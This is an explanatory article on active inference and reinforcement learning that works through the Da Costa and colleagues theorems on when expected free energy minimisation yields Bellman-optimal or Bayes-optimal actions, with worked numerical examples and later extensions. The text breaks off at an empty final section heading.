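# Karl Friston and coauthors on when active inference amounts to reward maximisation

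## What do reinforcement learning and active inference each ask an agent to do?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, many of them at University College London, have developed active inference, a theory of perception and behaviour. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts to make what happens to it match what it expects and prefers. Reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods in which an agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers use both to model decision-making in people, animals and robots, often on the same tasks. Between 2019 and 2023, Friston co-wrote papers that compare the two by simulation and by proving when they lead to the same actions.

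### Collecting reward

The comparison uses a simple kind of model, the finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP). *The Relationship Between Dynamic Programming and Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and time steps from 0 to T, where T is the horizon, the number of steps ahead for which the agent plans. It also has transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s) for being in state s. The agent always sees which state it is in.

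Other formulations, such as the one in *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025), let reward depend on the action as well as the state, and use a discount factor to make later rewards count for less. Neither difference matters much here, because one can always redefine the state to record the previous state and action, and a sum over finitely many steps stays finite without discounting.

At time t the agent tries to maximise the expected value of R(s_{t+1}) + … + R(s_T), the total reward still to come. It chooses a state-action policy, which is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) for every state and time. A state-action policy is Bellman optimal, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, if no other policy yields a higher expected total from any state at any time. This is a strong condition because it applies even to states that a sensible agent would never enter.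 Every finite-horizon MDP still has at least one such policy, and may have several.

Backward induction finds the actions that maximise expected reward. It is a method of dynamic programming, Bellman's approach to problems with several steps, and it solves the last step first. Suppose someone travelling to an appointment walks to either the train station or the bus stop, then either takes public transport or calls a taxi. Arriving on time is worth 10 by public transport and 6 by taxi, because of the fare, while arriving late is worth 0. The train runs on 70% of days, and the traveller finds out whether it is running only at the station. The bus arrives on time on 85% of days.

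The traveller works out the second decision first. At the station, if a train is running, the train (10) is better than the taxi (6). If there is no train, the taxi (6) is better than waiting (0). At the bus stop, the bus (0.85 × 10 = 8.5) is better than the taxi (6). The traveller then uses these best values to make the first decision. The station is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 and the bus stop is worth 8.5, so the station is the better first move.

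It wins only because the traveller can change plan on arrival. An action sequence is a list of actions fixed in advance. "Station, then train" earns 7 on average, "station, then taxi" earns 6, and "bus stop, then bus" earns 8.5, so someone who ranks these lists will wrongly set off for the bus stop. When only one decision is left, the two ways of planning cannot differ in this way. The two are easy to confuse because active inference papers use the word "policy" for an action sequence, while in reinforcement learning it usually means a state-action policy.

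The traveller also knew all the odds and payoffs beforehand. Engineers call that problem stochastic control. In reinforcement learning proper, the agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards and has to learn from experience. Some algorithms ("model-based") estimate these from data and use the estimates to plan. Others ("model-free") keep running estimates of how much reward each action brings in each state, without building a model. Da Costa and colleagues assume in their theorems that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. The theorems therefore relate active inference to the goal that reinforcement learning shares with stochastic control, and we can conclude little from them about how well either kind of agent learns. An active inference agent can also learn, by holding a prior distribution over whatever it does not know and updating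 it, but the proofs do not cover that case.

### Matching preferences

An active inference agent starts from a generative model, a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. In its simplest form this is P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s), the probability of an observation given a state multiplied by the probability of that state. For tasks with several steps, the model is usually a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which observations give the agent incomplete information about the state. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent near a source of heat. The warmth at its receptors is the observation, and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. In perception, the agent inverts the model to infer the probable temperature from the warmth.

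Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o). The trouble is the denominator, a sum over every possible state, which soon becomes too long to compute. The agent instead adjusts an approximate distribution, Q(s), until it lies as close as possible to the exact one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The agent cannot compute this divergence directly either, but it can compute and minimise the variational free energy, which equals

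F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o).

Surprise is the technical term for −log P(o), which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. Changing Q does not affect surprise, so an agent that lowers F by changing Q must be bringing Q closer to the exact answer. In an MDP this stage is trivial, because the agent sees the current state and its predictions about future states follow from the transition probabilities.

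Choosing an action requires a goal, and in active inference the goal is another probability distribution, the preference distribution C. Where a reward function attaches a number to each state, C attaches a probability. Da Costa and colleagues describe such preferences as an optimism bias: the model scores preferred sensations as more likely, which makes the courses of action that lead to them more plausible. The agent then scores its options by their expected free energy, G, where lower is better:

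G(actions) = risk + ambiguity

risk = KL[Q(states | actions) ‖ C(states)]

ambiguity = the entropy of P(observations | state), averaged over the predicted states.

Entropy is the average of −log probability, so it is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Risk measures how far the states the agent predicts are from those it prefers. Ambiguity is high where observations reveal little about the state. *Demystifying active inference* (Sajid, Ball and Friston, 2019) illustrates this by contrasting a dark place with a well-lit one, where ambiguity is low. The paper writes the risk term over observations instead of states. G can then also be written as minus the sum of the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states and the expected log-preference for what it will observe. An agent that minimises G therefore has a reason to gather information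 before committing to a course of action, without a separate bonus for curiosity.

In a fully observed MDP the ambiguity is zero, because the observation is the state. Only risk remains, and writing out the logarithm gives

G = KL[Q(states | actions) ‖ C] = expected surprise − entropy,

where the surprise is now −log C(states) and the entropy is that of the predicted states. Expected surprise draws the agent towards states that it prefers, much as reward would. The entropy term has no counterpart in expected total reward. It favours actions that leave the future more open.

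A small example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose there are two end states, A and B, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. One action, the sure route, always leads to A. The other, the gamble, leads to A 80% of the time and to B 20% of the time. A reward-maximising agent that gets more reward in A takes the sure route. For an active inference agent, the sure route has an expected surprise of 0.22 (in natural logarithms) and an entropy of 0, so G = 0.22. The gamble has an expected surprise of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.50, so G = 0. The active inference agent takes the gamble because its predictions then match its preferences exactly.

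Whether the two agents choose differently depends on how strongly C favours the better state. To compare them, Da Costa and colleagues turn rewards into preferences by setting C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where β is the preference strength. If A brings one unit of reward more than B, preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a β of about 1.4. At β = 4 the preference for A rises to 0.98, and the agent now takes the sure route. The theorems concern the zero-temperature limit, in which β grows without bound and reward outweighs everything else in G.

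An active inference agent can use G to choose an action in two ways. In the standard scheme, it scores whole action sequences by G, gives those with lower scores more weight, and takes the first action whose sequences have the most total weight. In sophisticated inference, a recursive scheme that Friston and coauthors published in 2021, it scores each action on the assumption that later actions will also minimise G in whatever states it then reaches. This second agent, like the traveller at the station, plans to decide again when it knows more.

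### From replacing reward to recovering it

Friston's earlier papers presented active inference as an alternative to reward. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel questioned whether optimising behaviour required reinforcement learning or control theory. Their demonstration used the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which a car must park at the top of a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

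Friston and his coauthors first built a training world with added forces that carried the car to the goal from wherever it started. The agent spent 16 trials there without acting, while random pushes displaced the car and the forces brought it back. From this, the agent learned to expect that kind of motion. They then moved the agent to the ordinary landscape and let it act. It acted to cancel the difference between what it sensed and what it expected, and the car reversed away from the goal, gathered speed and climbed. A random disturbance, like a strong wind, had little effect.

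This agent computed neither a reward nor a value function. Friston and his coauthors had already set the goal during training, by tuning the forces of the training world until the car's long-run distribution of positions and speeds approached a desired one, centred on the parking place. They acknowledge an implicit cost function in that controlled setting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a distribution over states can replace a reward function, but weaker evidence that behaviour can be optimised without anyone specifying what is good. The agent also did not plan in the later sense of comparing future courses of action by G. It followed the slope of its free energy from moment to moment.

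*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) also opens by contrasting minimising surprise with maximising expected reward. In 2012 Friston and coauthors extended the argument to discrete decision problems with hidden states. They replaced reward and cost functions with the agent's prior beliefs about how states follow one another and where they end up, a step that *What is value*, from the same year, also sets out. If prior beliefs can stand in for a cost function, one can ask which beliefs reproduce the behaviour of an agent that maximises reward, which is in effect the question the later proofs address. According to *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), the objective is still to maximise the evidence for a model of rewarded behaviour, under constraints set by costs, rather than to maximise reward itself.

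Sajid and colleagues released the first of the comparison papers as a preprint in 2019. It was a short review with one simulation, of an agent in a T-shaped maze. The journal *Neural Computation* published a much longer version in 2021 as *Active inference: demystified and compared*. That version gives active inference and reinforcement learning agents the same task.

The 2020 preprint on dynamic programming and *Reward maximization through discrete active inference*, which *Neural Computation* published in 2023, are versions of the same paper, which contains the proofs. The 2020 synthesis on discrete state-spaces, which also has Da Costa as first author, is a separate work and contains neither of the two theorems proved there.

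In the preprint's first abstract, Da Costa and colleagues call dynamic programming "a limiting case of active inference" on finite-horizon POMDPs. They also write that agents "maximise" expected free energy, which is a slip for "minimise". In the later abstract, they claim more narrowly that the standard scheme can be Bellman optimal for a horizon of 1 but not beyond, while sophisticated inference can be Bellman optimal for any finite horizon. The 2020 version already contained both theorems and treated the single step and the longer horizons in separate sections, so the emphasis changed more than the mathematics did. An agent using the standard scheme will not necessarily maximise reward over many steps, however strong its preferences, though a reader who knows only the first abstract could easily think it will.

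## When does active inference choose the reward-maximising action?

In a fully observed MDP with known transition probabilities and rewards, an active inference agent with strong enough preferences maximises reward if only one step remains, or if it uses sophisticated inference. Over several steps, how much reward standard active inference loses depends on how much the agent would gain by deciding again along the way.

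### From rewards to preferences

In their proofs, Da Costa and colleagues use the preference distribution already described, which in full is

C_β(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z_β,

where Z_β is the sum of exp(βR(s)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one state earns a unit more than another, C_β makes it e^β times as probable. The preferred probability of a whole trajectory, meaning the states from the next step up to the horizon, is the product of the probabilities of its states. It is therefore proportional to exp(β × total reward). Putting this into the formula for G gives, for an action sequence,

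G = −β × expected total reward − entropy of the trajectory + a constant.

The constant is log Z_β for each remaining step. Every action sequence has the same constant, so it cannot affect the choice.

Raising β magnifies differences in expected reward and leaves the entropies as they were. Lemma 14 states what follows. In the zero-temperature limit, an action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward among action sequences, and if several sequences tie for the highest reward, the agent takes one with the greatest entropy. (The 2020 preprint numbers this lemma, and the two theorems below, one higher.)

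The lemma is stated for the limit β → ∞, but a large enough finite β also works. With n steps left and |S| states, the entropy of a trajectory lies between 0 and n ln |S|. Suppose the expected reward of every suboptimal action sequence is at least Δ below the best. Then, once β exceeds n ln |S| / Δ, differences in entropy cannot put a suboptimal sequence ahead of the best one.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the tie-breaking as keeping options open. This is generous, because the entropy measures how unpredictable the future is, whether or not the agent can influence it. Given a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a coin toss for 1 or 0, the agent takes the toss, even though it has nothing left to decide afterwards. Minimising "risk" in this sense therefore differs from risk aversion in economics.

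The order of the steps also matters. The agent first minimises G at a finite β, and one then lets β grow to see which actions it settles on. If C is taken to its limit first, it becomes uniform over the states with the highest reward and zero everywhere else. A state with zero probability has infinite surprise, so G is infinite for any plan that might visit one. In many tasks that includes every plan, so G cannot rank them. The introduction to the 2020 preprint is unclear about this order, because it says that active inference reduces to dynamic programming when the preference distribution is already concentrated on reward-maximising trajectories.

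The lemma concerns expected reward, so the agent does not always pick the plan most likely to reach the best state, though Da Costa and colleagues at one point describe the limit that way. For example, a sure reward of 0.7 has a lower G than a 60% chance of 1 (and otherwise 0) for every β above about 6.7, even though the sure option never leads to the best state.

### The standard scheme

Standard active inference gives each action sequence a probability proportional to exp(−G), then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that start with the same action. When one step remains, each sequence is a single action, so the agent takes the action with the lowest G. In the limit, this action maximises expected reward (Lemma 14), so the standard scheme is Bellman optimal for a horizon of 1 (Theorem 15).

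Da Costa and colleagues explain that the scheme does not coincide with backward induction over longer horizons, because it considers all future courses of action, including ones that the agent would not follow once it saw where it was. A small example, which is not from their paper, shows what can go wrong.

From the starting position, Left leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and Right leads to room Z. The agent sees which room it has reached and moves once more. In X, Left gives a reward of 1 and Right gives 0. In Y, Left gives 0 and Right gives 1. In Z, either move gives 0.7. Entering a room gives no reward.

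| Plan | Expected reward | Entropy | G at β = 10, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then Left | 0.5 | 0.69 | −5.69 |
| Left, then Right | 0.5 | 0.69 | −5.69 |
| Right, then either move | 0.7 | 0 | −7 |
| Left, then the better move in the room reached | 1 | 0.69 | −10.69 |

The plan in the last row is Bellman-optimal, but no fixed sequence can express it. The standard scheme compares only fixed sequences, and among those Right is worth 0.7 and Left 0.5. It favours Right when 0.2β exceeds ln 2, or β exceeds about 3.47. At β = 10 it gives Right a probability of about 0.79, and this approaches 1 as the preference for reward (β) grows, even though Right earns less than the optimal plan.

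Below 3.47 the agent does go Left, but only because the entropy makes up for the lower expected reward. Replanning after the first move does not solve the problem either. Theorem 15 guarantees that the agent would choose correctly in X at a high β, but the agent does not take this into account when it compares Left with Right at the start.

In the limit of large β, the agent fails to maximise reward because it fixes its second move before it knows which room it is in. Summing over action sequences is not the cause. The sum includes poor continuations, but as β grows, the total for each action comes to depend almost entirely on the sequences with the highest expected reward.

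Da Costa and colleagues also mention an approximation to G that takes less computation and scores the states at each time step separately. In the example, it counts the uncertainty about the room twice, first in the room and then in the reward, so the agent switches to Right only at a β of about 6.9, although the choice in the limit is the same.

The standard scheme can also maximise reward over more than one step. If the outcome of every action is certain, the agent can foresee each state it will pass through, so a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as the best state-action policy. All the entropies are zero, so the sequence with the lowest G has the highest reward at any β. At a moderate β, the agent can still choose the wrong action, because it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with each action, and many fairly good sequences can outweigh a single excellent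 one. If outcomes are uncertain, the scheme still maximises reward in the limit of large β, as long as one sequence prescribes a best action in every state that might come up.

The later abstract's claim that the standard scheme can be Bellman optimal for a horizon of 1 "but not beyond" therefore means "not guaranteed beyond". Da Costa and colleagues also claim that sophisticated inference will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward-maximisation tasks, but their theorems do not show this. The difference could be large or zero, depending on how random the task is and how much the best later move depends on chance outcomes.

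### Deciding again on arrival

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, proposed a scheme that takes later decisions into account. They illustrate it with a three-armed gambling game. One outer arm gives a gain and the other a loss, while the middle arm reveals which is which. A player who chooses an outer arm cannot switch afterwards. Friston and colleagues argue that players who maximise expected payoff have no basis for choosing between sequences of moves, because all of them have the same expected payoff.

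This is true only of sequences fixed in advance. A player who will act on what the middle arm reveals expects a higher payoff from choosing it first, even without valuing information for its own sake. The game therefore distinguishes agents by whether they plan for later decisions, which a reward-maximising agent may or may not do.

Sophisticated inference starts from the last step and works back. For an MDP, Da Costa and colleagues write it as

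G(a | s_{T−1}) = KL[P(s_T | s_{T−1}, a) ‖ C_β]

G(a | s_τ) = KL[P(s_{τ+1} | s_τ, a) ‖ C_β] + E[G(a′ | s_{τ+1})],

where a′ is an action that minimises G in the state then reached. The cost of an action, as *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) puts it, is its local cost plus the expected cost of what comes after.

In the rooms example, ignoring constants, the best second move has a G of −β in X, −β in Y and −0.7β in Z. Going Left first adds −ln 2, because the agent does not know which room it will reach. The total G is therefore −β − ln 2 for Left and −0.7β for Right, or −10.69 and −7 at β = 10. Left has the lower G at every β, so the agent goes Left.

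By Theorem 16, this scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon in the zero-temperature limit, because it coincides with backward induction. Where several actions maximise reward, the agent again prefers those that maximise the entropy of future states. The proof uses induction on the horizon, assuming that the agent acts optimally from the second step onwards and showing that its first action maximises expected reward given those later actions.

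The theorem describes a slightly idealised agent, which assumes its later actions will strictly minimise G. In the original scheme, Friston and colleagues weight later actions by a softmax, which gives better actions higher probabilities but leaves some probability for worse ones. As β grows, the probability of a worse action shrinks exponentially, while the amount by which its G exceeds the minimum grows only in proportion to β, so the softmax makes no difference to the reward earned in the limit.

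Their other shortcut, which Theorem 16 does not cover, could matter more. To save computation, they stop searching a branch when the probability of an action or outcome falls below a threshold such as 1/16. An unlikely branch may contain a very large reward, so the search can miss the best action.

### The recursion is a Bellman equation

One can also derive Theorem 16 directly from the recursion, which shows in addition what the agent does when β is finite. This derivation is different from the paper's proof. Written out, the divergence for a single step is

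KL[P(s′ | s, a) ‖ C_β] = −βE[R(s′)] − H[P(s′ | s, a)] + log Z_β,

where H is the entropy. Let V_τ(s) be minus the lowest G available in state s at time τ, with the constants removed. The recursion then becomes

V_τ(s) = max over a of { βE[R(s′)] + H[P(s′ | s, a)] + E[V_{τ+1}(s′)] },

with V_T = 0. This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP in which taking action a in state s earns βE[R(s′)] + H[P(s′ | s, a)]. A reinforcement learning agent that received this reward, and learned to maximise it, would choose the same actions as the sophisticated agent at every β, apart from ties.

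Theorem 16 follows because the total entropy over T steps is at most T ln |S|, while β, which multiplies the original reward, can be arbitrarily large. Let δ be the smallest expected reward an agent can lose, across all states and times, by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. Once β exceeds T ln |S| / δ, the sophisticated agent takes only Bellman-optimal actions.

The standard scheme uses the same modified reward. The entropy of a trajectory under a fixed action sequence is the sum of the expected entropies of its steps, so G for the sequence is again minus the expected total of βE[R(s′)] + H[P(s′ | s, a)], plus a constant. The two schemes assign value to outcomes in the same way, but they compare different plans, and the standard scheme includes a summation step that the other does not.

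The recursion is safer to work from than the summary formula that Da Costa and colleagues derive from it. The last line of their derivation takes a divergence between whole trajectories and averages it over action sequences. Read literally, it scores each sequence as if the agent had fixed it in advance. In the rooms example, this would give Left a G of −5.69 at β = 10 instead of −10.69, and the agent would go Right. One line of their proof also gives the entropy the wrong sign. Neither error affects the theorem, which holds for the recursion as they define it.

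Friston and colleagues had already noted a "formal similarity" between the recursion in sophisticated inference and the Bellman equation. They point out that sophisticated inference works with beliefs about states, while the Bellman equation works with the states themselves. This difference disappears in a fully observed MDP because the agent is certain of its current state.

In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) give three general conditions for a Bellman recursion: the future must depend on the past only through a suitable summary of it, the total return must be composed of local returns, and it must be possible to average over uncertainty one step at a time. The recursion is possible for the modified reward in a fully observed MDP because the current state is the summary, the rewards of the separate steps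 add up, and the agent can take expectations one step at a time.

In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) derive a similar result for tasks with hidden states in which an agent gathers observations and then commits to a final action. They also set V = −G and obtain a Bellman equation, but in theirs the term added to the reward is the information the agent expects to gain.

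### Making the planning cheaper

Since the recursion is a Bellman equation, an active inference agent can solve it by dynamic programming. Working backwards, the agent needs to evaluate each state only once per time step, rather than again on every branch of a search tree that leads to it. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) built a planning algorithm on this principle in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*.

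Their example is a task with 100 states, eight actions and 15 time steps. Scoring every action sequence takes about 3.5 × 10^15 calculations, and a full sophisticated tree search takes about 3.5 × 10^43. Their method fills in a table of 12,000 entries, one for each combination of state, action and time step. Each entry requires a sum over up to 100 next states, so the total is closer to a million calculations, but it grows only in proportion to the number of time steps.

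Paul and colleagues tested the algorithm in grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal square. The agent earned ten points for reaching the goal and lost a little for every step. In the harder versions, they added 25% noise to the agent's movements and to its observations of its position. The agent also had to learn the transition probabilities, so these tests go beyond the conditions of the theorems.

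Planning 80 steps ahead, the agent did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard model-based reinforcement learning algorithm. It did better when the goal moved to a random square every ten episodes. But in the first episodes, it took longer to find the goal than an agent that moved at random. The researchers attribute this delay to exploration.

The result with the moving goal is weak evidence that minimising free energy itself helps. The active inference agent stored its goal separately, in C, and could replace it as soon as it found the new goal. Dyna-Q had to revise the values it had learned for many squares. A reward-maximising agent that kept its reward function separate from its model and planned by backward induction would have had the same advantage.

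The agent's C put all its preference on the goal square and zero on every other square. If those zeros are exact, C is already at the limit of infinite β, and G is infinite for any plan that might miss the goal. A working program has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers, which amounts to choosing a large but finite β.

Paul and colleagues also tested an agent that needs less computation because it plans only one step ahead. It learns C from experience, raising its preference for a square when that square earns reward or leads to others that it already prefers. C then acts partly like a value function, because it reflects rewards that are still several steps away. This agent improved with practice but performed worse than the agent that planned 80 steps ahead.

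## How much of the result holds with hidden states or moderate preferences?

With moderate preferences, an active inference agent may give up some reward for entropy, but the maximum loss shrinks as β grows. With hidden states, sophisticated inference still maximises reward in the zero-temperature limit if the agent's beliefs about the state are exact. An agent using the standard scheme can fail to gather information it needs, and a stronger preference for reward can then lower the reward it earns.

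### Moderate preferences

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 0.7 and a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 0.2, which is worth 0.6 on average. Leaving out constants, G is −0.7β for the sure reward and −0.6β − ln 2 for the gamble. The agent therefore gambles when β is below 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. Entropy only breaks ties in the limit of infinite β, but below this threshold it lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1.

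The entropy over n steps is at most n ln |S|, so the expected reward of the plan with the lowest G is at most n ln |S| / β below that of the best plan the agent compares. Whether β is moderate depends on the units of reward. Counting the same rewards in pence instead of pounds, without changing β, makes the preference a hundred times as strong.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (or control as inference) also trades reward for entropy. The agent minimises a KL divergence from a target distribution built from the rewards. Da Costa and colleagues call this similar to active inference on MDPs. They add that, loosely speaking, such methods minimise risk, while active inference also minimises ambiguity.

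How similar the two are depends on whether the randomness that counts is in the agent's actions or in what follows them. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm of this family, rewards randomness in the agent's actions. Offered the choice above at β = 5, a Soft Actor-Critic agent takes the sure reward 62% of the time and the gamble 38%, and it is more likely to take the sure reward at every β. An agent that minimises G at β = 5 always gambles, because G counts the randomness of what follows the action.

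### Hidden states

In Proposition 18, Da Costa and colleagues prove a POMDP counterpart of their lemma about action sequences. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that its inference is exact, meaning that Q equals the distribution Bayes' rule would give. Under these assumptions, an action sequence that minimises G in the zero-temperature limit maximises expected reward among action sequences. If several sequences tie on expected reward, the agent takes one with the highest entropy minus ambiguity.

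G now equals −β × expected reward − entropy + ambiguity, plus a constant. The proof needs only one new step, which is to show that ambiguity, like entropy, does not grow with β. Exact inference matters because the agent calculates expected reward from Q. If Q is wrong, the agent maximises an incorrect estimate of expected reward.

Like the lemma, the proposition ranks only action sequences. This is a weakness because the usual standard in a POMDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which chooses each action based on everything observed so far.

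In the text, Da Costa and colleagues go further and write that, given exact inference, their results for the standard scheme and for sophisticated inference (Theorems 15 and 16) also hold in POMDPs. They give no separate proof, but one can prove it by treating the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each hidden state, as the state of a new MDP. The agent always knows its own belief, and can reach only finitely many beliefs in a finite number of steps. The recursion is then a Bellman equation over beliefs. Its reward is β times the expected reward plus a bounded entropy and ambiguity term, so a large enough β makes the agent Bayes-optimal, as in the fully observed case.

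### Paying for a cue

A small example, again not from their paper, shows what the standard scheme can miss. A hidden context is left or right with equal probability. The agent first either visits a cue that reveals the context, which reduces its reward by 0.1, or waits in a place where it sees only the result of a coin flip. It then chooses the left arm, the right arm or a safe option. An arm gives a reward of 1 if it matches the context and 0 otherwise, and the safe option gives 0.7. The final observation is unambiguous.

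Every plan below has an entropy of 0.69, because the agent does not know the context at the start. The values of G again omit the constant.

| Plan | Expected reward | Ambiguity | G at β = 5 | G at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then safe option | 0.7 | 0.69 | −3.50 | −7.00 |
| Cue, then safe option | 0.6 | 0 | −3.69 | −6.69 |
| Wait, then an arm chosen in advance | 0.5 | 0.69 | −2.50 | −5.00 |
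| Cue, then an arm chosen in advance | 0.4 | 0 | −2.69 | −4.69 |
| Cue, then the matching arm | 0.9 | 0 | −5.19 | −9.69 |

As in the rooms example, an agent using the standard scheme never considers the best plan, which is the last one. Among fixed sequences, visiting the cue lowers ambiguity by ln 2 and reward by 0.1, whatever the agent does next, so the agent visits it only when β is below about 6.93. The threshold is the same as for the gamble because both offer ln 2 for 0.1 of reward. Under sophisticated inference, the agent plans to use what the cue reveals and visits it at every β.

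At β = 5, the standard agent visits the cue, replans once it knows the context, and takes the matching arm, earning 0.9. At β = 10, when its preference for reward is stronger, it waits, takes the safe option and earns only 0.7.

In the 2020 preprint, Da Costa and colleagues advise keeping the preference strength finite while the agent is still learning about its environment. The example supports that advice for the standard scheme. It also counts against their claim in the same preprint that active inference agents "will always explore until uncertainty is resolved", because the agent in the example never explores at β = 10. In the final version, they write more cautiously that agents explore until "enough" uncertainty is resolved.

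However, a finite β doesn't make the agent judge information by how useful it is for getting reward. If the cue revealed something irrelevant to the reward, such as the colour of a hidden wall, the agent would still give up reward to see it, up to the same β. And if the waiting place showed a blank wall instead of a coin flip, the agent would skip the useful cue at every β. A blank wall reveals nothing about the context, but the agent can predict perfectly what it will see there, so the ambiguity is zero. Da Costa and colleagues describe minimising ambiguity as making observations maximally informative, but it makes them predictable once the state is known, which is a different property.

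### Approximate inference and unknown models

Real agents seldom meet the condition of exact inference, because they usually search for Q within a restricted family of distributions that may not contain the exact answer. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the published version of sophisticated inference does not generally infer states exactly, so how far it maximises reward in practice depends on how accurate its beliefs are. They do not bound how much reward an agent loses through a given error in Q.

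In an appendix, Da Costa and colleagues describe how an agent without a known model could learn which states produce reward. The agent treats reward as an observation and counts how often each observation occurs with each state. Since it does not see the state, it divides each count among the possible states according to its beliefs at the end of the trial. If those beliefs are inaccurate, it assigns counts to the wrong states and learns a wrong model. The authors say the agent is not guaranteed to learn the true relation between states and observations. They blame such failures on approximations that treat too many quantities as independent, and compare the result to "jumping to conclusions too quickly".

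For this kind of learning, Friston and coauthors move the preferences from states to observations and argue that the two versions of risk agree when inference is exact, but exact inference is not enough. Suppose two rooms look identical and the agent prefers one of them. Even if it knows exactly which room each action leads to, the rooms differ in risk over states but not in risk over observations. The two versions agree if observations identify the state. Letting the agent observe its reward helps because the rooms then look different.

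### The distance from the Bayes-optimal policy

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares the standard scheme with the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent again has a known model and exact beliefs, but its preferences are over observations and its horizon is infinite, with discounting.

Wei first shows that minimising G over action sequences is equivalent to solving an unusual MDP over beliefs, in which the agent predicts how the state will change but ignores how future observations will update its beliefs. This is called open-loop planning. An open-loop planner that cared only about reward would have no reason to visit the cue, but G provides one by adding the expected information gain as a bonus.

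The main theorem bounds how much reward each planner can lose relative to the Bayes-optimal policy:

loss without the bonus ≤ A + (D + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²

loss with the bonus ≤ A + (D + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)² − (D + 1) I / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max the largest reward in absolute value, and I the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. D is an upper bound on how much more often the planner reaches any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does. A covers the planner's remaining errors, which Wei assumes the bonus does not worsen.

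The bonus lowers the bound on the possible loss, but often only slightly. The reduction is the information term multiplied by (1 − γ) / (γ R_max), or about 1% of that term when γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1. Reducing the bound does not prove that the actual loss is smaller. The theorem also requires an information gain of at least 2, in natural logarithms, at every step. A cue that settles a question with two equally likely answers provides only 0.69, so the theorem does not cover the example above. In that example, the bonus closes the whole gap when β is below 6.93 and none of it when β is higher.

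Wei's conclusion about sophisticated inference supports the unproved extension by Da Costa and colleagues. This agent does plan with the beliefs it will have after future observations, so only the information bonus separates it from the Bayes-optimal policy. The bonus has a weight of 1/β relative to reward, so it vanishes as β goes to infinity. At a moderate β, the bonus can distract the agent from the task, because the agent values one bit of information at ln 2 / β units of reward whether or not it has any use for that bit.

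Wei's comparison also weakens the claim by Da Costa and colleagues that active inference has the advantage of exploring without an ad hoc bonus. A Bayes-optimal reward maximiser needs no bonus to explore. It visits the cue because this raises its expected reward from 0.7 to 0.9. The standard active inference scheme does depend on a bonus, because its planning ignores how it will use the information.

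### Active inference as a convex problem

In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) let the agent choose among state-action policies, including random ones. They describe a policy by the probability that the agent is in each state and takes each action at each time. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities. Their version of G adds the negative entropy of the state at each time, which is a convex function. Minimising G with a fixed model is therefore a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one.

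This lets them prove how fast their algorithm approaches the minimum of G, a computational question that Da Costa and colleagues do not address. The algorithm repeatedly solves a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem, with extra reward for states that the current policy seldom reaches. After K rounds, the G of the best policy found so far exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times 1/K.

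When β is finite, the agent of Milosevic and colleagues has a different objective from sophisticated inference. Suppose one action leads for certain to state A and another to state B, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Sophisticated inference scores each action separately and always goes to A. The agent of Milosevic and colleagues goes to B a fifth of the time, so that it visits the states in the preferred proportions. In general, no fixed reward function reproduces this behaviour, because the value of a state depends on how often the policy already visits it. In a fully observed MDP, the entropy still stays bounded as β grows, so this agent also maximises reward in the limit.

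The result is limited when states are hidden, because the actions the agent imagines while planning depend on the hidden state itself. In the cue example, an agent with a high β would plan to wait and then take the matching arm, for an expected reward of 1. On reaching the arms, it would not know the context, so it would choose at random and earn 0.5 on average. Milosevic and colleagues extend the result to policies that also depend on past observations, but in the imagined future these policies still have access to the hidden state. Convexity therefore makes the planning problem inside the model easier to solve, but it does not make the solution Bayes-optimal.

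They also consider an agent that refits its model to the data its own behaviour produces. If small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in the fitted model, at least one policy stays the same after the agent refits the model and updates its plan. They leave open whether learning ever reaches such a policy and whether the model is accurate when it does.

### Deriving G from variational inference

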